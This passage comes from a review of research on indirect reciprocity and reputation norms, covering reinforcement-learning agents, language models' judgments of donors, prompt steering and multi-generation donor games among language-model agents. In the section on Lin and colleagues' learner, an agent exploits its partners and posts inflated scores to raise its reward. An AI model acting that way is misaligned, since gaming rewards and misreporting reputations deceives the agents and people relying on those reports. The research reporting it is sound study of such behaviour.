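The experiment also measured only half of indirect reciprocity. Residents acted as if their neighbors' opinions mattered, but the researchers did not observe whether neighbors treated volunteers any better. *Helping in humans and other animals* makes this criticism of a prominent field study, arguing that concern for reputation is not the same as indirect reciprocity, in which others voluntarily reward people with good reputations. Van Apeldoorn and Schram found evidence of such rewards in their experiment on website members.

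Being watched may have little effect where people do not respond to what they see. Yoeli and colleagues describe an American laboratory experiment in which players contributed heavily to a group project when they also met in two-person games, where they could respond to one another's contributions. When researchers repeated the experiment with Romanian students, the two-person games had no such effect, because the players did not penalize those who had contributed little.

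## Agents that learn reputation rules from reward

People in experiments have practiced judging others all their lives, so laboratory results cannot show whether reputation-based helping would arise without that practice. The evolutionary models don't show this either, because they give players ready-made strategies and let the successful ones spread. Computer scientists can test this with reinforcement learning, in which a program starts by choosing more or less at random and gradually repeats the choices that earned it the most reward.

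### Why independent learners settle on refusal

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the basic experiment with ten agents that met in random pairs. Both agents in a pair chose at the same time whether to help the other, so each encounter was a prisoner's dilemma. A central program applied stern judging and gave every agent a public label, 1 for good or 0 for bad. The agents used Q-learning, in which each agent kept a table of the estimated value of helping and of refusing, given the reputations involved. Each agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the option with the higher value, then updated its table based on what it earned.

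An evolutionary model predicts as much as 70% cooperation under stern judging for a population of this size when b is five times c. At that ratio, the learners did hardly any better than under a norm that labels everybody bad. Even when b was ten times c, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

A donor pays immediately, while any benefit comes later from someone else, and only if that person treats well-regarded people better. Suppose donors help good recipients with probability p and bad ones with probability q. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a good recipient instead of refusing has a good label rather than a bad one at its next encounter. That is worth b(p − q) on average, so helping pays only if

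b(p − q) > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile only if donors are more than 20 percentage points more likely to help good recipients than bad ones. At the start, donors choose at random, so they help good and bad recipients about equally often, and an agent that helps loses 1 and gains nothing in return. The agents therefore learn to refuse, and they keep refusing because universal refusal is stable under every norm. Each agent also learns as if the others' behavior were fixed, although they are all changing at once.

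### Seeding the population with helpers

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed agents that always help partners labelled good and refuse those labelled bad. Cooperation rose abruptly when the fixed agents made up 20% of the population, and the remaining learners adopted the same rule. The same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. The inequality above gives almost the same threshold. If the other learners ignore labels, a learner in a group of ten with two fixed agents meets one of them in two encounters out of nine, so p − q is 22%, just over the required 20%. With one fixed agent, it would be 11%.

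The fixed agents also establish what the labels mean, which learners cannot know in advance. Stern judging works just as well if agents reverse the meanings of the labels. If everybody helps agents labeled 0 and refuses those labeled 1, the norm labels everybody 0 and they all receive help. Without fixed agents, some learners can adopt one convention and some the other, and the two groups then refuse to help each other.

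This confusion limited another remedy, an "introspective" reward, in which part of each agent's reward was the payoff its own policy would earn against a copy of itself. Two copies that help each other earn b − c each, while two that refuse earn nothing, so the bonus directly favors helping. Cooperation rose to at most 75% with the bonus alone, and to at least 90% when only 5% of agents were also fixed. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) also combines reputation with steering agents and intrinsic rewards. The rewards raised cooperation significantly in some of its games but not in all.

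### When the agents also do the judging

In these experiments the researchers supplied the norm. Anastassacos and colleagues also tried letting the agents learn how to label each other. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labeled both players. Agents received no reward for judging well, so a useful label could benefit the agent that assigned it only indirectly, by making others' behavior more selective.

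Without help, these agents learned to refuse everybody. When half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%, and about three quarters of the time the agents settled on image scoring and the rule of helping only agents with good reputations.

Image scoring was also the most common rule in the laboratory experiments that classified individuals. Anastassacos and colleagues call the outcome a stable equilibrium, although theorists had found that image scoring alone cannot keep cooperation stable when players make mistakes. The outcome probably persists because of the added reward and the fixed half of the population, which refuses bad recipients whatever the consequences.

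### Learning to help across two groups

In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) kept the norm fixed but made it easier for agents to connect a benefit with the act that earned it. Their 50 agents played the one-sided donor game, and whenever an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its most recent choice as a donor. For example, if b = 10 and c = 1, an agent's table might assign a value of 0 to helping a good recipient. Each new experience has a weight of 0.1, so helping lowers the value to −0.1. If the agent then receives help, the value rises to 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.91.

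The population had a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5. Agents could treat their own group differently from the other, and the norm could also distinguish between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

They first checked which of 65,536 combinations of a norm and two group strategies were stable. If the majority refuses everybody, the minority cannot sustain helping even among its own members, who have about 90% of their encounters with the majority. The majority, however, can keep helping its own members even if the minority refuses everyone. The norms that did best on both cooperation and fairness used either simple standing or stern judging for encounters within a group, and either of the same two rules for encounters between groups.

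The learners did not reach all of these good outcomes. When b was ten times c, they came close to the predicted cooperation and fairness if stern judging applied to everybody. If simple standing applied between groups and stern judging within them, the runs ended in each of three patterns about equally often.

Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm, and the payoffs may explain why. Under simple standing, helping a bad recipient lowers an agent's payoff by only 1, which is easy to miss among random fluctuations. Under stern judging, the agent also loses reputation, which can lower its payoff by up to 10 more. But when b was lower, a strict norm was not enough, and whether the agents came to cooperate depended heavily on how many started with tables that already favored helping only good recipients.

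### Tracing a payoff back through reputations

A Q-learner learns an action's value by trying it and observing the results. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) instead calculate that value in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. In their version of the donor game, gifts range from 0 to 1, and after each gift the recipient posts a public score between 0 and 1 about the donor. A single learner joins a population that follows fixed rules. It has two small, randomly initialized neural networks, one for choosing its gifts and one for choosing the scores it posts. Its only reward is its payoff in the game.

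The method calculates how the learner's total payoff would change if it gave slightly more. The extra gift has a cost, but it also changes the recipient's score, which changes the learner's reputation and therefore what a later donor gives. Let s be the rise in reputation per unit of extra gift, and r the rise in the later donor's gift per unit of reputation. With only one later donor, giving more pays if

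b × s × r > c.

The product s × r has the same role as p − q in the earlier inequality. With more donors there are many such paths, because each changed gift also changes another reputation. The program adds up their effects with backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a neural network affects the result. Here the calculation runs backward through several agents instead of one network.

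Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with three untrained agents, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, with b = 2 and c = 1:

1. Ann gives Cara 0.503, and Cara posts a score of 0.393 about her.
2. Ben sees that score and gives Ann 0.559. Ann posts a score of 0.466 about him.
3. Ann sees Ben's score and gives him 0.500.

Ann's payoff is −0.503 + 2 × 0.559 − 0.500 = 0.115. Her giving rule affects her payoff directly in steps 1 and 3, and indirectly through Cara's score and Ben's response to it. Her scoring rule also affects her payoff, because the score she posts about Ben influences how much she later gives him. For one weight in Ann's giving network, the backward calculation gave an effect on her payoff of 0.0100 per unit of change. Changing the weight slightly and replaying the game gave 0.0101.

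A real learner cannot see the other agents' rules, so it fits models of those rules to the agents' public gifts and scores, and runs the calculation on those models.

In one test, the learner faced two stern judges. Their scores followed a smooth version of the norm, where x is the gift and y the recipient's reputation:

score = ½ [1 + tanh(5(x − ½)) × tanh(5(y − ½))]

Because tanh has the same sign as its input, a larger gift raises the donor's score if the recipient's reputation is above ½ and lowers it if below. With b = 10 and c = 1, a learner with access to the judges' actual rules learned in all five runs to give generously to well-regarded recipients and almost nothing to the rest. When it used its own models instead, it did so in seven of ten runs, but only after a period of random play to gather varied data. Three standard methods that learn from sampled payoffs always ended up giving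 about the same amount to everybody.

In a harder test, the learner had to give selectively and also post informative scores. One of its two opponents gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were high, while the other never gave. The learner succeeded in all 20 runs and earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation.

In that test, the same agents met repeatedly. When each agent gave to each of the others only once, the learner's scores became uninformative in all seven runs, although it still gave selectively in six. So selective giving emerged from indirect reciprocity, but the learner's gossip was informative only when it met the same partners again.

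The learner also exploited its partners when this increased its reward. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, where mutual help is worth 3 points per round, it scored 3.62 per round by occasionally refusing to help well-regarded partners before its own reputation suffered. In a population where agents gave in proportion to the recipient's reputation, it learned to post the top score for everyone, because inflated reputations led to more giving overall. Lin and colleagues limit their claims to a single learner among fixed opponents, so the results show an agent adapting to an existing norm rather than a population creating one.

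### Making reputation part of the reward

Other researchers get populations of learners to cooperate by rewarding a good reputation directly. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, add an internal reward to what agents earn in the game. This reward mainly penalizes an agent for having a lower reputation than its peers and, to a lesser extent, for letting them take advantage of its efforts. Its strength varies from agent to agent to reflect differences between people. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) addresses the same concern for reputation in a public goods game that unfolds over space and time. Building this concern into the reward is a reasonable way to model people, who seem to care what others think of them, but it cannot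 explain how the concern arises.

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ren, Yao and colleagues let agents learn how to assess one another, but they too tie each agent's reward to its reputation. By default, their published code adds four times an agent's reputation to its payoff. Lin and colleagues object that this assumes what the experiment is meant to demonstrate, that a higher reputation is beneficial.

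The objection also applies to Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, who study how far opinions need to travel. In their first game, 15 agents sit at three tables of five, and the seating changes at random in each of 1,000 rounds. Each agent chooses once per round whether to help or refuse everyone at its table. Reputations then form in three steps:

1. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and +1. It raises its opinion of a tablemate who helps and lowers its opinion of one who refuses, unless it refused as well, in which case its opinion stays the same.
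2. Each agent averages its opinions with those of all agents within a set distance. Since the seating changes, so does the network through which opinions spread.
3. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it over recent updates.

Agents without reputations learned to refuse to help, while those with reputations helped in about 95% of rounds. How far opinions spread made little difference, perhaps because agents soon met most of the others.

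The reward can explain this result without indirect reciprocity. Wu and Silva add an agent's reputation to its payoff in every round. Among helpers, an agent that always helps earns 2 points plus a reputation of nearly 1, for a total of about 3. An agent that always refuses earns 3 points plus a reputation of nearly −1, for a total of about 2. Helping therefore earns a higher reward even if the other agents ignore reputation.

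In their second game, Harvest, ten agents gather apples, which stop growing back in areas the agents have picked bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from play for a while. Under the researchers' assessment rules, firing at a well-regarded agent counts as bad but firing at a badly regarded one does not, which is a form of justified refusal. Agents averaged more than 110 apples each with reputations and about 50 without.

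How far opinions spread did matter in this game. When agents shared their opinions with the whole population, they collected the most apples and aimed more of their shots at badly regarded agents, but the apples were divided less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone then targets an agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without this inequality. All the agents reported their opinions truthfully, so the experiment does not test dishonest gossip.

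### Learning without human examples

An agent can learn from interaction alone to give to agents with high scores and withhold from those with low ones. Lin and colleagues' learner started with random networks and had no prior information that a high score was good. It learned the rule because following it earned more reward. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners did the same once there were enough fixed agents among them. A language model that refuses to help a refuser, by contrast, may be repeating a pattern from the human writing it was trained on.

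There is much less evidence that agents can learn an assessment norm from reward. Researchers usually supplied the norm. When Anastassacos and colleagues' agents learned to use image scoring, half the population had fixed behavior and the learners received an extra reward.

Lin and colleagues contrast their learner with Zhu and colleagues' language-model agents, whose cooperation draws on social reasoning already present in the model. They suggest placing a learner like theirs in a population of language models as a baseline, to help distinguish between what an agent can learn from payoffs alone and what depends on the language models' existing reasoning.

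## Which norm language models apply when asked to judge

Reinforcement learners begin with no standard of good conduct, so researchers usually give them one. A language model can judge a donor before playing any rounds, because its training text contains many examples of people judging one another. Developers don't choose an assessment norm for their models, as Pires and colleagues point out, so the norm a model applies is a by-product of its training.

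### The 43,200 prompts

Pires and colleagues assembled short stories from interchangeable parts. In one, the model is told that it knows Liam and Yumi and that it thought Yumi was bad when it last saw her deal with someone. Yumi now asks Liam for money, and he refuses. The model must then judge Liam as either "good" or "bad".

The researchers wrote the story in five wordings. They used 16 names, which make 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient, and nine topics, one of them blank. Each combination comes in four cases, because the donor either helps or refuses and the recipient is either good or bad. That gives 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each case.

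A model's norm is a set of four numbers, the shares of donors it rates good among those who help a good recipient, refuse a good one, help a bad one and refuse a bad one. Stern judging is (1, 0, 0, 1) in that order. The preprint's methods text gives it the same code as shunning, evidently by mistake. Every model ran at temperature 0, so these shares reflect differences between the stories. A score of 0.5 means the model rated the donor good in half of the stories, not that it was equally likely to give either answer to each one.

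The stories don't explain why Yumi is bad. She may have refused to help others or done something unrelated, so a model that excuses Liam may simply be applying a rule that bad people deserve less help. The stories also don't give Liam an earlier reputation, so the test cannot distinguish simple standing from L1 (standing), the member of the leading eight that best matched the judgments of Japanese participants. Those two norms differ only when the donor is already bad.

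### Good recipients and bad recipients

The models nearly all agreed about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 approved of helping one practically every time, and the other two, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, did so 96% and 85% of the time. The table shows how often each model called the donor good in the other three cases, in order of how readily it approved of refusing a bad recipient:

| Model | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Refuses good |
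|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 61% | 1% | 0% |
| **Phi-3.5 mini** | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| **Mistral Small** | 98% | 11% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 96% | 14% | 0% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 100% | 21% | 1% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 100% | 30% | 14% |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| **Mistral Large** | 99% | 36% | 2% |
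| **Gemma 2 9B** | 99% | 50% | 3% |
| **Grok 2** | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 100% | 53% | 16% |
| **Phi-4** | 100% | 53% | 3% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 84% | 68% | 3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 69% | 20% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 62% | 70% | 3% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 97% | 73% | 25% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 27% | 83% | 2% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 100% | 84% | 85% |

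Fifteen models approved more than 95% of the time when someone helped a bad recipient. One of them, Llama 2 7B, judged nearly everyone good. The other fourteen fall between image scoring and simple standing, from Phi-3.5 mini, which approved of 3% of refusals to help a bad recipient, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which approved of 73%.

Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B judged almost every refusal to help as bad, along with many acts of help to bad recipients, which puts them between image scoring and shunning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule when the recipient was bad.

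Some models are lenient about refusals in general, so a high figure in the middle column doesn't always mean that the model was excusing justified refusals. The gap between the last two columns better measures how much the recipient's bad reputation affected the judgment. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 14B both approved of 30% of refusals to help a bad recipient, but the gap is 16 percentage points for DeepSeek and 24 for Qwen. It is 80 points for Llama 3.3 70B and just under 50 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models that look closest to simple standing.

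Pires and colleagues report that most model families moved from image scoring towards simple standing as they became newer and larger. GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad recipient more than twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Phi-4 approved of it far more often than Phi-3.5 mini. The comparison doesn't show whether age or size was responsible. The two Qwen models belong to the same generation and differ only in size, while Mistral Large is two months older than Mistral Small. Gemma and Llama don't fit the pattern.

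Some answers are also missing because the researchers' program dropped replies that it could not read as "good" or "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B often gave such replies. Llama's were mostly long explanations containing both words. Claude's and Phi-4's were mostly refusals to judge, which were more common when the donor had refused to help or when the story left out the costs and benefits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62% therefore covers only the donor refusals that it judged.

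### Models and people in the same order

When people had the option, they did something close to declining to judge a refusal. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, 604 Japanese participants rated donors from 0 to 100 and put a justified refusal near the middle, as Yamamoto and colleagues' participants had. They rated a donor about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one. Among donors who had helped, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by only about 4 points.

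The models rank the four cases in the same order as people do. On average, the 21 models called the donor good 99% of the time for helping a good recipient, 88% for helping a bad one, 42% for refusing a bad one and 10% for refusing a good one. People also put a justified refusal in the middle, but they did so by giving it middling ratings, while the models had to pick one of two words and picked "good" in some stories and "bad" in others.

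### Names and topics

Much of that variation came from the story's topic. Some stories say only that the recipient needs help. Others specify the kind of help, what it would cost the donor, and how much more it would benefit the recipient. In one of these, the recipient needs money to eat. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the request was specific and the costs were stated than when the request was vague and no costs were given.

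Donor games always state the cost and the benefit. The averages in the table include the vague stories, so they probably overstate how readily these models would excuse a refusal in a donor game.

Names made a smaller difference. The 16 names were typical of men or women from Western countries, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa. The largest differences by gender or region were almost 10%, mostly in judgments of refusals. Models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man and stricter when a man refused to help a woman. Verdicts stayed close to the average when donor and recipient were the same gender. Differences by region were larger when the two names came from different regions.

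People's judgments depend on group membership too, although the groups in the Japanese experiment were arbitrary, based on which of two painters participants preferred. The recipient's reputation affected ratings of helpers about 6 points more when the helper and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group.

Models also differed in how much the names and setting affected their verdicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave nearly the same verdicts regardless, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the most sensitive. The one model near stern judging was in this sensitive group, so it applied that norm unevenly.

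### A population that consults the model

Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen to human cooperation if everyone let a language model judge others for them. In the simulation, 100 people play the donor game, and each person always helps, always refuses, or helps only recipients they consider good. Everyone not involved in an encounter watches it, consults the same model and adopts its verdict on the donor. Donors who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation 1% of the time.

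Reputations settle first and determine what each strategy earns. People then tend to copy those who earn more, and now and then somebody switches strategy at random. The researchers calculated how often the population would be in each possible mixture of strategies over the long run, and from that the share of encounters that end in help, which they call the cooperation index. With b = 5c and public reputations, it is approximately:

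| Norm | Cooperation index |
|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | 0.96 |
| **Simple standing** | 0.75 |
| **Image scoring** | 0.51 |
| **Shunning** | 0.24 |

Most of the tested models apply norms between image scoring and simple standing, at an index of 0.5 to 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation. Pires and colleagues conclude that as models move towards simple standing, their norms become better at supporting cooperation when reputations are public.

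That conclusion is doubtful for some of the newer models. The range from 0.5 to 0.75 assumes a norm that always condemns refusing to help a good recipient, and several models sometimes approve of it. When the researchers used all four of GPT-4o's numbers, cooperation was low, which they attribute to the model approving of 20% of such refusals. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also produced very different amounts of cooperation, although they judge encounters with bad recipients fairly similarly. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved of a quarter of refusals to help a good recipient, while Phi-4 approved of 3%.

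Llama 2 7B is the extreme case. Its norm produced no cooperation at all because, by a rough calculation, a lone refuser earns more than a discriminator. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator who gets help whenever they need it and helps in return earns 5 − 1 = 4 points over one turn in each role. A lone refuser keeps a good reputation about 85% of the time and so earns 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 points without helping anyone.

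The ranking reversed when reputations were private. The norms of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced almost no cooperation, while those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Small, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are all close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount. People who consult the same model can still disagree, because each gives it their own opinion of the recipient.

The simulation may exaggerate other disagreements. It treats a score of 0.53 as a 53% chance of approval, drawn independently for each observer. At temperature 0, two people who described the same act in the same words and held the same opinion of the recipient would normally get the same verdict from the model. How often real users would disagree depends on how differently they describe the act, which the study did not measure.

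Pires and colleagues acknowledge two larger assumptions, that everyone has access to the same model and that everyone fully accepts its opinion. Earlier research suggests that language models can influence people's judgments, but it is much less clear whether people would take a model's advice about who deserves a good reputation.

### Steering the verdict with an extra instruction

If a model's norm is unsuitable, a user might try to change it by adding to the prompt. Pires and colleagues tested four additions:

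- **Universalisation** asks the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged by the same reasoning.
- **Empathising** asks it to consider what it would have done in the donor's place.
- **Signalling** asks whether its opinion clearly rewards cooperative behavior and discourages the opposite.
- **Motivation** points out that its opinion can affect whether other people help in future, and adds that "our goal is to maximize cooperation".

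The table gives detailed results for four models. The first figure in each cell is how often the model called a donor good for helping a bad recipient, and the second is how often it called a donor good for refusing to help one.

| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 62%, 70% | 100%, 53% | 61%, 1% | 100%, 21% |
| **Universalisation** | 47%, 43% | 100%, 47% | 1%, 0% | 100%, 15% |
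| **Empathising** | 61%, 68% | 100%, 84% | 31%, 0% | 100%, 14% |
| **Signalling** | 64%, 30% | 100%, 37% | 32%, 0% | 100%, 15% |
| **Motivation** | 87%, 44% | 100%, 48% | 83%, 0% | 100%, 15% |

The two instructions that state a goal, signalling and motivation, had the most predictable effects. Signalling made every model stricter about refusals, and motivation moved every model towards image scoring. The size of the change varied widely, though. Signalling cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing a bad recipient by 40 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 7B's by 5.

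Empathising made Phi-4 much more forgiving of donors who refused to help a bad recipient, hardly affected Gemini 1.5 Pro, and made Llama 3.1 8B harsher on everyone. Universalisation reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good recipient from 85% to 2%, so a population that followed its judgements would consider almost everyone bad.

The motivation prompt, which tells a model to maximize cooperation, does not reliably increase it. The prompt shifts the model's judgments away from stern judging and toward image scoring. In the researchers' simulation, image scoring supports about half as much cooperation as stern judging when reputations are public. The shift is an improvement when reputations are private, but the prompt doesn't tell the model which case applies. A plausible explanation for the shift is that praising help and condemning refusal is the most obvious way to encourage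 helping.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge groups of three

None of those four instructions specifies which acts the model should approve of. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reports a test that comes closer to doing so, using two later models and the three-player game described earlier. Each prompt gives the assessed player's reputation and action, and the number of good partners. Under each type of prompt, each model judged all 12 cases 50 times, for a total of 600 verdicts.

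Wei and colleagues called the actions X and Y to avoid suggesting the answer with the words "cooperate" and "defect". The descriptions are less neutral than the labels. Action X is to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", and action Y is not to do so. The model then judges whether the action is acceptable.

With this basic prompt, both models came close to applying image scoring. They approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, although the prompt told them to consider the partners' reputations.

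Two longer prompts changed the pattern. One included a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common, labeled "non-binding inspiration only". The other gave the aim as finding rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and stated that withholding help from players with a bad reputation can be acceptable. With either addition, the models approved less often of a good player who contributed when both partners were bad, and more often of players who did not contribute. Some of this shift is compliance, since both prompts state that a refusal can be justified.

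The models still only occasionally approved when a good player withheld cooperation because of one bad partner, so they didn't follow the "one bad" half of the principle that Wei and colleagues had found to keep group cooperation stable. With "cooperate" and "defect" in place of X and Y, the models showed the same shift towards punishing bad partners but still rarely applied the principle.

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to protect cooperation against free riders. Under their summary of the leading eight, an observer should disapprove when a player withholds from a good recipient, and approve when a good player withholds from a bad one. But a good player who withholds from a group with one good and one bad partner does both at once, and the summary doesn't settle how to judge that. Theorists answer the question by working out which norms free riders cannot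 invade. A model that disapproves because one partner is good has not misread its instructions.

The longer prompts also made the models more likely to approve of a bad player who did not cooperate with two bad partners. In donor games with private opinions, Schmid and colleagues found that norms fail if they approve of a bad player for refusing to help another bad player. If the same is true in groups, the added background could make these models less suitable as judges where opinions are private.

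### How the two studies fit together

If the trend that Pires and colleagues describe had continued, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have excused refusals at least as often as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the basic prompt, they mostly did not, even when both partners were bad. The trend may have reversed, but the tests differ too much to tell. In the earlier test, models read stories about named people and gave an opinion of the donor. In the three-player test, they judged whether an action was acceptable in an abstract game with reputation tags. The three-player prompt also states the cost of contributing and the multiplier, and stating costs made the earlier models stricter about refusals.

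The two studies also measure different kinds of variation. Pires and colleagues varied the wording thousands of times, so their scores show how a model judges across many situations. Wei and colleagues repeated each question 50 times at temperature 0, which tests whether the answer is stable but not whether a different description would change it. The topic strongly affected the earlier models, so the default verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could depend partly on the phrase about shouldering a burden.

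Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies. Pires and colleagues published the journal version in September 2026, still with 21 models, and the preprint lists none released after February 2025. Wei and colleagues ran their queries between September and December 2025. The scores therefore describe particular versions, and a model family's earlier scores are a poor guide to its later ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of refusing a bad recipient 14% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the same company released four months later, approved 62% of the time.

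*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026) tested a related question on 19 configurations of language models, including some later models. The models decided whether a kidney should go to patient A, to patient B, or to one of them at random. Patient B had damaged their own health but had since stopped. The models registered patient B's responsibility, but many still chose the random option, especially the more capable ones. Rewording that option, for instance as flipping a coin, made no difference. Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose patient A. People chose the random option about a third of the time. Patient B had not refused anybody help, so the study does not test indirect reciprocity, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that calls someone bad would also refuse to help them.

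## Donor games played over generations of language-model agents

Researchers can use the donor game to test whether models withhold help from those with bad records. Vallinder and Hughes also let successful strategies spread. They wanted to know whether populations of agents that start with no reputation rule could develop one over several generations, as they believe human societies did. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all 2024 models that have since been replaced by their developers, so the models' scores are now mainly of historical interest.

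### From one generation to the next

Each run has 12 agents built on the same model and lasts ten generations. A generation goes as follows:

1. Each new agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy.
2. The agents play 12 rounds in changing pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. Donors see the recipient's latest gift and up to two earlier gifts in the chain behind it, and the recipient gets double what the donor gives.
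3. The six agents with the most units survive and keep their strategies.
4. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and the prompt tells them to modify this advice to create their own strategy.

Nobody retrains the model along the way. All that changes is one sentence in each agent's prompt.

Agents who receive in the last round finish ahead of those who give in it, whatever their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes therefore run the game twice in each generation, so that each agent receives in the final round once, and rank agents by their average score. Their prompt gives agents the goal of accumulating units, so the experiment cannot show what the agents would care about without it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) finds this limitation in much of this research.

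### What the final score measures

The measure of cooperation is the average number of units per agent after round 12. Each agent starts with 10. If all donors give everything, each recipient has 10 + 20 = 30 units after round 1. In round 2 those agents give away all 30, and their recipients, who had nothing, have 60. The amount doubles every round and reaches 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 after round 12. Half the agents then hold that much and the other half hold nothing, so the highest possible average is 30,720.

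Because gifts compound, the score exaggerates differences in generosity. If every donor gives the same share of their holdings each time, the averages are:

| Share given each time | Average units after round 12 |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 10 |
| **10%** | 19 |
| **20%** | 37 |
| **50%** | 394 |
| **75%** | 3,483 |
| **100%** | 30,720 |

A population that always gives half of what it has therefore scores only about 1% of the maximum.

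### Claude rose, GPT-4o fell

Only Claude's average score rose over the generations. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed both researchers for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, puts it at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, compared with a few hundred for Gemini. Claude's score corresponds to agents giving about three quarters of their holdings each time. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. In the conference version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes show all five GPT-4o runs below 40 units and falling, which corresponds to giving a fifth or less.

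These differences persisted when Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. Claude still improved, Gemini changed little and GPT-4o declined. However, showing donors a shorter history weakened Claude's improvement.

Cooperation also failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. In those two, first-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% of their holdings, while in the three successful runs they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold of cooperation inevitably ends up in mutual refusal. The evidence is thin, because even if initial giving made no difference, the two failed runs would also be the two with the lowest initial giving one time in ten. They charted ten more Claude runs with the same settings but did not report how much the first generation gave, so those runs don't settle the matter.

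### Adding the option to punish

In another version, donors could also spend some of their units to take away twice as many from the recipient. The agents' prompt included a warning that others might punish them too.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on final holdings |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 14.29% | fell substantially |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.65% | rose slightly from a very low level |
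| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.06% | rose |

Gemini's losses are easy to explain, since every unit spent on punishment destroys three units in total. Claude's gain is harder to explain. Vallinder and Hughes attribute it to Claude's use of punishment, but Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 in five runs with two games per generation.

The threat of punishment may have been enough to produce the gain, or the extra sentences in the prompt may have led agents to write different strategies from the start. The gain could also be due to chance. Two of Claude's five runs without punishment had failed, so five new runs with fewer failures would have raised the average even if punishment had no effect.

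Newer models that reason at length before answering may be less likely to enforce norms. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found that reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less than models without explicit reasoning across six cooperation and punishment games.

### Why Claude's agents became more generous

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for Claude's improvement: its agents started out more generous, selection removed free riders, or newcomers tended to rewrite strategies to be more generous.

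Claude's agents started out generous, but a generous start doesn't seem to be enough for giving to grow as theirs did. One first-generation Claude strategy opens with a gift of 40%, compared with 20% in a GPT-4o strategy. Gemini's first generation was nearly as generous as Claude's, yet its giving grew much less. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he also tried to make GPT-4o more generous through the prompt. Explicit instructions to cooperate worked, as did giving every agent the same cooperative personality, but hints that others would return cooperation had surprisingly little effect. None of these changes made GPT-4o's giving increase from one generation to the next.

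Selection can increase giving only if generous agents end up richer than stingy ones. In the best Claude run, survivors had given more than eliminated agents in six of ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce at least six heads 38% of the time, so the count for Claude could easily be due to chance.

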